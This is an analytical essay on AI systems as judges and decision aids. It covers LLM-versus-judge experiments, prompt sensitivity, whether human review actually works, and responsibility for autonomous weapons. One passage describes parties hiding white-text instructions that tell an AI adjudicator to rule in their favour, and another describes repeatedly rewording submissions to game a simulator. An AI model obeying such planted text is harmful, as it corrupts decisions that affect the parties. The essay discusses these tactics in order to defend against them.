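A model that never invents a case may still decide differently from a human judge, and researchers have tested this by giving both the same hypothetical disputes. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, used a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

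Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, a test of legal decision-making that federal judges and law students had already taken. GPT-4o followed precedent, and sympathy did not affect its decisions. The law students decided in the same way, but the judges were swayed by sympathy and did not follow precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, and none worked.

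The researchers later repeated a second experiment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In the test case, a driver gives a friend a lift, the friend is injured in an accident, and the court must choose which of two states' laws applies. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* explains that versions of the case varied in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a fixed rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 applied the law correctly every time, while the 61 federal judges in the original study did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected from choosing between the two states at random.

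The judges in these experiments knew that no real person would suffer from a mistake, so they may have been less careful than they are in court. Even so, a choice-of-law question under a fixed rule has a right answer, and judges who miss it have made a mistake. The war crimes result is more open to argument. A Washington Post column, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said the judges' response to sympathy could show their fallibility or their superior wisdom, though an unsympathetic defendant has good reason to see it as fallibility.

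Posner has doubts about rule-following machines despite these results. In an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. LLMs learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision and leave out whatever else influenced the judge.

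Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this rigidity more broadly. They ran six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the rules against what seemed fair, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents barely changed their answers. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid.

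Suppose a shopkeeper must give notice by 1 March to renew a lease, but gives it on 3 March after a week in hospital. The landlord lost nothing by the delay. A strict reading of the lease would end the business, and many judges would look for a lawful way to save it. Going by Katz and Zamir's results, a model told to apply the lease would probably rule for eviction, while a model told to be fair would probably allow the renewal even if the notice came six months late. The person who writes the instruction would therefore decide thousands of cases without hearing any of them.

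All three models now have much stronger successors, and GPT-4o was already dated when the study appeared. Newer models may balance law and fairness better, but GPT-5's perfect score suggests that progress at first made models more exact in applying rules, which is a different skill. Katz and Zamir's method could show whether that is still true, because it compares models with people and doesn't need a single correct answer.

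### Rewording the question

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. This is an advantage, because two people with the same case should get the same result, but the consistency holds only for one model and one set of instructions. In Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, researchers asked five leading models 158,388 times whether a company should break a contract when it gets a better offer and can fully compensate the other side. With no special instructions, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Lawyers have argued for over a century about whether a contract is a promise to keep or a choice between performing and paying, and a court that bought one of these models would be taking a side, probably without knowing it.

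Small changes in the wording of instructions can also change a model's verdict. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether models that grade texts give the same verdict when the researchers rephrase the grading instruction. Average agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, 0.52 below the study's baseline. The models graded chatbot conversations and answers to questions, and two of the five, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024.

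The difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict the consistency that Katz and Zamir found. A deadline in a lease leaves much less room for interpretation than the question "is this conversation interesting?" If the same pattern holds in law, models would be most consistent on questions with a clear rule and least consistent on questions that contested cases often depend on, such as whether a delay was "reasonable" or a builder took "proper care".

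Parties could exploit this instability. In March 2026 the AAA announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the technology of its AI Arbitrator to predict how a case might go from one party's submissions. It is meant to help lawyers decide whether to settle, but a claimant with a weak case could also keep rewording it until one version wins, much as an official can keep asking a model until it recommends a nuclear threat. Lawyers already rehearse their arguments, but they can't test drafts on the human judge who will hear the case.

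The trick works only if the wording, rather than chance, causes the different results. *JudgeSense* (2026), a set of 880 test items, accounts for models sometimes giving different answers to an identical prompt. If a wording won in the simulator by chance, it might lose in the real case. A tribunal could reduce the effect of wording by having the model restate each side's argument in plain, standard terms before deciding, and the effect of chance by running each case several times. It should also swap the order of the parties, because models that compare two texts tend to favour whichever comes first, and claimants normally file first.

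Other manipulation is plainly dishonest. A party can put white text on a white page, invisible to a person but readable by the software, with an instruction to find in that party's favour. *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) summarises a warning about this that English judges received in October 2025. Software can strip out hidden text fairly easily. Forged invoices are harder to deal with, especially in arbitration without witnesses, where nobody has to answer questions about them.

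### Dissent and the development of law

Language models tend to agree with one another more than with people, so asking several of them the same question may not be a good safeguard. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner? (2026)* used three human experts and three LLMs to assess legal reasoning about human rights cases. When they rated how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement was 0.41 among the models and only 0.09 among the experts. Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus, at between 0.16 and 0.33. Three models that agree may therefore share a bias.

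*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three trained examiners and 26 LLMs marked the same 15 Thai bar exam answers. On the contested answers, one examiner consistently read the marking rules differently from the other two. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority view.

For an exam this may be harmless or even desirable, but courts develop the law partly through minority views. In 1896 only one justice of the US Supreme Court, John Marshall Harlan, voted against racial segregation on trains. The court unanimously adopted much the same position for schools in 1954. A model trained on the case law of 1950 would have learned from a great deal of precedent for segregation and one famous dissent. A model can write a good dissent if asked, but the danger is that nobody will ask, particularly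 in the lower courts, where an unusual case first has to be noticed.

Letting a machine decide an $18,000 dispute over unpaid wiring work would do little harm to the development of the law, since hardly anyone expects such a case to change it. The harm would be greater if most small disputes moved to machines, because judges would see fewer of the cases that show where a rule works badly. Private arbitration already has this effect, as its awards are usually confidential.

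### Is predicting a judgment the same as judging?

Suppose engineers fixed all these faults, so that nobody could tell a model's rulings from a good judge's. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh argued that we should then accept the model as a judge. He proposed a contest in which a program and, say, ten average human performers each complete ten tasks, such as writing opinions, and a panel of experts assesses the results without knowing who wrote what. If the program does at least as well as the average performer, it is good enough, since courts are staffed by average judges rather than the best ones.

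The panel of experts would judge the program's opinions by how persuasive they are. Volokh reasons that if the experts are persuaded, they have in effect concluded that the result is right. He also reasons that a program able to write persuasive briefs could write the best argument for each possible outcome and then choose the most persuasive one. Courts would first let the program draft opinions for judges, then let it make decisions once judges consistently adopted its drafts. He would test fact-finding separately, since a persuasive account of events may be false.

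LLMs have made this contest practical, and the AAA's process closely resembles its first stage. But the contract experiment shows a gap in the criterion. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 could presumably each write a persuasive opinion for its preferred answer, so both might pass the test while deciding the same case in opposite ways. The test would show that both results are defensible, but not which one a court should impose. Human judges also disagree in this way, but governments appoint many of them, with differing views, and the public can debate the appointments.

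In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that AI systems cannot give valid judgments, however accurate they become. Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a creature that predicts every ruling word for word from patterns in earlier texts. If it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why, its only truthful answer is that certain words tend to follow certain other words. That gives Tom no reason why he *ought* to pay, whereas a human judge would at least offer one, even if it was a bad one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks the same problem applies to AI systems because they also rely on correlations.

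One could reply that an LLM's opinion does contain reasons of the right kind, such as that Chris delivered the goods and Tom had promised to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would answer that the decision is not based on them. Posner similarly says it is unclear whether an LLM's stated reasons produced its answer, but he also stresses that human judges' official reasons often differ from their real ones. Disqualifying judges on this ground would therefore rule out many humans too. Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may give the reasons some influence on the result, though that text does not always accurately record how the model reached its answer.

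Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection is weaker when the machine only assists a human arbitrator. If the arbitrator reads a draft, finds its reasons sound and signs it, the arbitrator has adopted those reasons and can defend them to Tom. If the arbitrator signs without reading, nobody has judged the case in Ebrahimi Afrouzi's sense. The objection also matters less when the parties mainly want a number. Two insurers splitting the cost of a dented car may not care whether the sum is based on correlations, as long as it is close to what a court would award.

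### Official positions

Almost all official bodies accept AI that helps judges and reject AI that replaces them. The judges of England and Wales described their approach as "cautious but positive" in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026. They will adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and testing. Their October 2025 guidance already made each judge personally responsible for anything produced in the judge's name. UNESCO takes a similar view in its guidelines for courts. In India, the Kerala High Court went further in 2025 and barred the state's district judges from using AI to reach findings or write judgments.

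Vos wanted a more open debate than these positions suggest. In his April speech *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) predicted that machines will decide many routine cases as reliably as people do, at first only when both parties agree. His main example is damages for personal injury. Once a court has established who was at fault and how bad the injury is, the sum depends largely on what courts awarded in similar cases. He has suggested that many claimants would rather have a figure now than wait two years for a judge to reach much the same one. Le Club des Juristes, a French group of academics, has also recommended considering algorithms for such claims.

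Assessing damages is less mechanical when the injury is unusual. A broken finger does more harm to a violinist than to most people, and a table of past awards may not include any violinists. Making the award an offer that either side could refuse would solve most of this problem, because the violinist would go to a judge and the others would take the money.

Vos thinks courts should not impose machine-made decisions on people who have not knowingly agreed to them, and that English law would need legislation to allow it. He retired in autumn 2026. His successor, Sir Colin Birss, had been the judiciary's lead judge for AI since 2023, according to Legal Cheek's *Sir Colin Birss named next Master of the Rolls* (2026).

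Vos admits that the distinction between support and replacement is hard to apply. An LLM that a judge uses for legal research can also answer the question the judge is supposed to decide, much faster than the judge can check the answer. He expects a judge given 1,000 recommended decisions to end up approving them under pressure of time and money. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 21 working days. If a court allowed less time than that, the LLM would be deciding most of the cases, even if the court's official policy was to use it only for support.

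## Whether human review works

Many official policies require human involvement in AI decisions, but a judge who quickly signs 1,000 AI-recommended rulings could still satisfy them. European law lets people contest an automated refusal and ask for human intervention, the Pentagon requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and the judges of England and Wales accept AI as support but not as a replacement. These policies assume that a human reviewer makes decisions better, or at least safer. Researchers have tested this assumption in more than a hundred experiments and often found it to be wrong.

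### What a reviewer has to add

A reviewer changes a result only by overruling the machine, which helps only when the machine is wrong. For example, a reviewer who reads 1,000 machine decisions might correct half of the mistakes but reverse 5% of the correct decisions.

| Machine's error rate | Machine's mistakes | Mistakes the reviewer corrects | Mistakes the reviewer adds | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
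| 20% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 4% | 40 | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

The reviewer removes 60 mistakes overall when the machine is wrong 20% of the time, but adds 39 when it is wrong 2% of the time, despite working just as carefully. Once the machine's error rate falls below about 9%, the reviewer adds more mistakes than they remove. The total still falls as the machine improves, so an institution that tracks only the total may not notice that the reviewer is making the results worse.

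Reviewers do better than this mainly when they have information that the machine lacks. A reviewer with the same file as the machine can only repeat its work more slowly, whereas an underwriter who asks for rent receipts has new evidence. Finding it takes time, which an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target does not have, and enough skill to recognise what matters. Reviewers also need real authority. A Chinese judge can depart from the software's recommendation, but may have to justify any sentence that triggers a warning. Finally, reviewers need a reason to disagree with the machine, and a manager who counts only closed cases encourages them to accept its decisions.

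Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists performed better when they had information about the patient that the AI did not have. The AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 70%, and the AI gives 70% because of the same shadow. If the two readings were independent and the chance of disease was 50% beforehand, the combined chance would be 84%. Because both readings rest on the same shadow, the right answer is still about 70%. Radiology software has improved since the experiment took place in 2022, but a better model would not stop people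 from counting the same evidence twice.

### Too much trust and too little

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation long before courts and banks used AI. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The students with the aid did worse. They often missed events that the aid failed to mention (omission errors). They also followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it (commission errors). In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and found that both novices and experts made such errors, whether working alone or in teams, and that training and instructions did not prevent them.

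People also reject good advice from algorithms, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, such as forecasts of how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An arbitrator could adjust a suggested sum for damages in this way, but an officer who must approve or reject a strike cannot.

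The theory of effort predicts that people make less effort when the AI is better. The best-known test of this, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found both problems at once. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to pick out the job applicants with strong maths skills. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so the applicants' real scores were known. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received AI recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and were told which.

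Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds more, while those with the 85% AI spent slightly less, so people put in less effort when the AI was better. The evidence that they also made worse decisions is weak. Recruiters with the weaker AI were right about 75% of the time and those with the stronger AI about 74%, a gap that could easily be chance. The weaker AI had a clearer advantage only on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, and that result was borderline statistically significant.

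Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time if the recruiters had followed it, and that their interventions lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Recruiters whose AI was almost always right, and who knew this, still reached only about 85%. In this experiment, recruiters therefore lost more accuracy by trusting the AI too little than by making too little effort. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because the two groups were treated only slightly differently and the result barely reached statistical significance. It is also unclear what the recruiters were reacting to, since the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several words as well as in the accuracy figure. For example, recruiters read that the firm was "very pleased" with the candidates the stronger AI had selected, but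 only "pleased" with the weaker one's.

### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise that its product improves human decisions even when the product would do better alone.

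The results depended on the task. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options, as when approving a loan or a strike. They gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, but this gain could be chance because it rests on only 34 results. In a creative task, a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person had the final say. Human review takes this form in most official policies.

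Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate on each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review works worst on tasks where the AI outperforms people, which are the tasks institutions have the strongest reason to automate.

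Showing reviewers an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. A refused borrower still needs an explanation to contest the decision, but a bank should not expect explanations to make its staff more accurate. Many participants in these experiments were online workers with little at stake, and none of the tasks were ones that neither people nor AI could do alone. Advice also brought no significant improvement in the Dane County bail trial, which involved real defendants.

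*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested several ways to divide work between people and AI. About 3,500 paid Americans judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o estimated the chance that each statement was true. GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time. In the second stage of the experiment, people alone were right 68.9% of the time, and people who saw GPT-4o's estimates and made every decision were right 72.3% of the time. The best arrangement, which was right 74.9% of the time, let GPT-4o decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest. On those remaining statements, people did almost as well without seeing GPT-4o's estimates.

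The participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the machine's answer was certain than when it was completely uncertain. When the machine was confident, they still did worse than if they had agreed with it. Their trust in the machine was about right, but they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The radiologists, by contrast, judged their own readings fairly well but trusted the machine's too little. Warning staff not to distrust the software might therefore help professionals but do little for amateurs.

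An August 2026 update of the paper estimates how the same arrangements would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, using the internet. The model alone is right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its estimates and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best split between people and the model would reach 86.7%, with people handling 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. People would check about 139 statements in every 1,000 to remove roughly three mistakes. These figures depend on people responding to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The participants were also amateurs, and a specialist with access to private records might add much more.

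### Assuming that the machine shares your aims

Reviewers will rarely question a decision if they believe the machine would choose as they would. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested this belief in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. In January 2025, they asked 300 Americans to make choices involving money, and then to predict what an AI chatbot would choose for a user. Participants earned a bonus if their prediction came close to GPT-4o's average choice.

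In one task, people decided how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They gave 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but GPT-4o gave 49. In another, a bet with a 35% chance of tripling the stake, people wagered 32 tokens and expected the AI to wager 36, but it wagered 12. People also tended to expect the AI to share their tastes, so more generous people predicted that it would give more. Those with more experience of AI did this too. People project their tastes onto other people to a similar degree, but they predicted other people's average choices more accurately than the AI's.

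He and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that these beliefs would lead people to delegate too much, and that a better AI can leave them worse off. Suppose a cautious default gives someone a loss of 4, in money or regret. Delegating to an AI would give a loss of 9, but the person underestimates this by half, expects 4.5 and keeps the default. With an improved AI the loss would be only 6, but the person expects 3, so they delegate and end up 2 worse off than before. The researchers did not let anyone hand a decision to the AI, so these results come only from the model.

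The same mistake could affect a court that asks an LLM how to weigh a defendant's freedom against public safety. Each judge might assume that the model's weighting matches their own, and all of them could be wrong. Newer models may be closer to average human choices, but one answer still cannot match the preferences of people who disagree. As a simple precaution, officials could write down how they would decide a few sample cases and compare their answers with the model's before anyone relies on it.

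### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do the job these policies give them (Green, 2021). He argues that the policies make matters worse by reassuring the public and allowing agencies to use flawed tools without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who approved the result.

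The Loomis ruling illustrates Green's point. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a secret score partly because they could weigh it against other facts, but the court had no evidence that judges did this well. Green also says, in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), that human overseers have "many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

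Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, and show with evidence that any human review it promises will work. The public would then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the tool. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, but it would also slow the adoption of tools that are better than what they replace, such as the automated processing that helped Black-owned firms get pandemic loans. An agency should therefore have to produce evidence about its existing human decisions too.

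In most of the experiments where human review failed, a person saw the machine's answer and then decided. An agency could test other forms of review before making promises to the public.

### Better ways to review

Lenders already **split cases** between machines and people when they send applicants who score between two cut-offs to an underwriter. This works if the machine's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and if the institution eventually learns who was right, so that it can set the cut-offs well. Bail courts learn this only for the people they release, and lenders only for the applicants they accept. The machine may also be confident when it makes its worst errors. A model could correctly recognise a building but rank it highly as a target because of an outdated file, as may have happened at Minab, and no reviewer would receive the case. As machines improve, people will decide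 fewer cases and may lose the skill to decide them well.

In a **blind second opinion**, the reviewer decides before seeing the machine's answer, and a third person examines any disagreement. This prevents automation bias in the first review, but it saves no labour and depends on the third person's skill. Suppose the machine is right in 90% of cases and the reviewer in 80%, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases they disagree 260 times, and the machine is right in 180 of those. The third person must therefore pick the right side more than 69% of the time to beat the machine alone. If the machine is right in 97% of cases and the reviewer still in 80%, the threshold is 89%. A second opinion also adds little if the reviewer and the machine rely on the same faulty file.

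**Planted test cases.** Airports add pictures of weapons to some X-ray images of luggage and record whether the screeners notice. A bank could do the same with forged payslips. These tests measure attention and help maintain it, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. As machines make fewer mistakes, their reviewers face the same problem. But someone has to invent the planted errors, and a machine that outperforms its reviewers may make errors that nobody thought of. A planted military target would also need a separate safeguard so that nobody could attack it.

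In a random audit, a separate team re-examines a small random sample of decisions with plenty of time and access to other sources. Audits can reveal a pattern that no single reviewer would see, though usually too late to help the people in the sample. They also become more expensive as errors become rarer, because they need larger samples. If 300 audited decisions contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions without an error.

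Auditors may also be wrong more often than the machine they are auditing. When Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answers, 12 of the official answers were wrong or ambiguous. Counting every disagreement as a machine error would have given more than twice the true number of mistakes. Auditors should therefore investigate disagreements instead of just counting them.

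**Tracked overrides.** The institution records every override, the reviewer's written reason and, where possible, what happened next. It can then give more freedom to reviewers whose overrides help, like the minority of bail judges who did better than the algorithm when they departed from it. This takes a lot of data, because someone tossing a coin would be right in at least 12 of 20 overrides a quarter of the time. A reviewer who almost never overrides may be inattentive or may be working with an excellent machine, and the institution can find out which only by planting test cases. Requiring written reasons only for overrides also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, so an institution that wants honest review should sometimes ask for reasons for approvals too.

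Institutions can also limit what a reviewer may change. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 strikes, 20 of them wrong, and an officer may cancel strikes but not add any. If the officer cancels ten of the wrong ones and 49 of the right ones, as in the last row of the first table, overall accuracy falls. The review is still worthwhile if hitting a wrong target is more than 4.9 times as bad as missing a right one, and many people would say it is when civilians could die. The same rule is harder to defend for bail, because a judge who could release people against the machine's advice, but not detain them, could not detain a defendant who had threatened a witness if the score left out the threat.

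## Who answers for a machine's decision

Even careful reviewers miss some mistakes. An officer who cancels ten of 20 wrong strikes has still approved the other ten, and the families of the dead will want to know who is responsible. The officer may blame the software that proposed the targets, the commander may blame the officer, and the supplier may blame the army's data. *No One to Blame* (2026), an interview study of people who work on AI, quotes an engineer who finds it difficult to "point the finger at someone" when a system is probabilistic. Campaigners against autonomous weapons warn of a responsibility gap, but philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist.

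### The argument from control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term with an argument about control. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, it is usually clear who had that control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it is responsible for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

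A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make mistakes to improve. A person cannot always supervise it, since it may act too fast or have information the person lacks. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which seems unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

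The argument covers fewer of today's systems than it may seem to. Lenders usually train a scoring model, test it and keep it fixed until the next version. The PSA, the bail score with public weights, adds up nine facts the same way every time. A bank that can run a fixed model on last year's applications has far more control than the maker of the lift.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he asks who would be responsible for these.

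The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. The more the aircraft learns and chooses for itself, the less the programmers could have foreseen, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander would be responsible if the weapon were merely unpredictable, like a shell that lands off target. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish the commander for its choices. Punishing the aircraft makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously. An aircraft like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

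Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too immature to answer for what they do. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical. Requiring human approval would help only for a time, because fast combat and weak radio links push armies to drop it. Even with approval, some of the problem remains, since a pilot may rely on an AI system to tell friend from foe.

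Sparrow's argument depends on how independent the weapon is. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like artillery. A drone that dives at whatever matches a tank profile selects its own target by the Pentagon's definition, but it has no reasons of its own, so even on Sparrow's account its commander is responsible. The argument is stronger for an LLM agent that plans an attack in many steps and weighs considerations that nobody gave it.

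### Responsibility for choosing to deploy

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that commanders control something that matters even when they do not control the particular attack. The paper defines a commander as controlling an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations where the commander gives the order, and in none where the commander does not. By this definition, a commander who launches a drone does not control whether a particular farmer dies, but does control the risk that some farmer dies, because that risk appears when the commander launches the drone and not otherwise.

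Suppose a drone has a 2% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle on each flight. A commander who launches it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one such attack, and can hardly call it unforeseeable. Matthias dismissed this kind of knowledge because a statistic about how well most lifts work is no guarantee against errors. He and Himmelreich therefore disagree about whether responsibility requires control of the harm itself or only of the risk. Everyday morality supports Himmelreich's view that control of the risk is enough, since we blame drunk drivers even though they don't choose whom they hit.

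Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children in central Africa, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the killings they carried out. Handing a dangerous task to someone who is nearly competent is negligence, much like letting a learner drive alone.

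Simpson and Müller do find a smaller gap in responsibility. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods, because a bridge that could survive anything would cost too much. If a driver takes a seven-tonne lorry over a five-tonne bridge and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If the builder skimped on the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if a flood expected once in 300 years brings down a sound bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could have a permissible level of failure too, provided that the risk falls fairly on the people exposed to it. They also think governments have a duty to regulate the weapons' design.

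A single wrong attack is weak evidence that a weapon fails to meet such a standard. If the permitted rate is one error in 1,000 attacks, a weapon that exactly meets it still has a 26% chance of at least one error in its first 300. Only the total number of errors over many attacks can show a breach, so an army that does not count its weapons' mistakes cannot know whether a weapon is defective.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that an AI system is legally an object, like a dog, so liability for the harm it does must fall on a person or a firm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker can owe compensation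 even if it was not careless. The rules cover injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so they would not help someone refused a loan because of a faulty model.

People want more than compensation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and drone swarms, lists four things that can be missing: someone to blame, an explanation for the people affected, an explanation to the public, and someone able and motivated to prevent the harm. After a drone strike, a bereaved family may receive compensation but no explanation, and the payment won't make the next strike safer unless it is large enough to change the army's behaviour.

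### Blaming the nearest person

After a complicated failure, one person often gets too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology.

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines blamed human error. Operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had put up with a recurring filter problem for weeks. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. News reports focused on the pilots, but Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and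 had started to replace them, and years of watching an autopilot had given the junior pilots little practice at flying by hand.

In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. The software failed to recognise her, the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving, and the safety driver was looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

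Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took most of the blame. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and that investigators had worked for months before the press reported the story. Operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident becomes news at once and a video or log shows a moment when they might have stepped in. An officer who approves strikes is in that position, because the log will record each approval under the officer's name.

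People may even blame themselves for a mistake that an AI could have made. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which about 1,800 participants were told about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The description didn't indicate which member had caused it. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that team member. They apparently saw the AI as having less freedom to act differently. The mistakes were imaginary, and a real loan officer whose job was at risk might be less willing to accept blame. But a firm that blamed an employee to protect its software would find many observers ready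 to agree.

### Banks, commanders and judges

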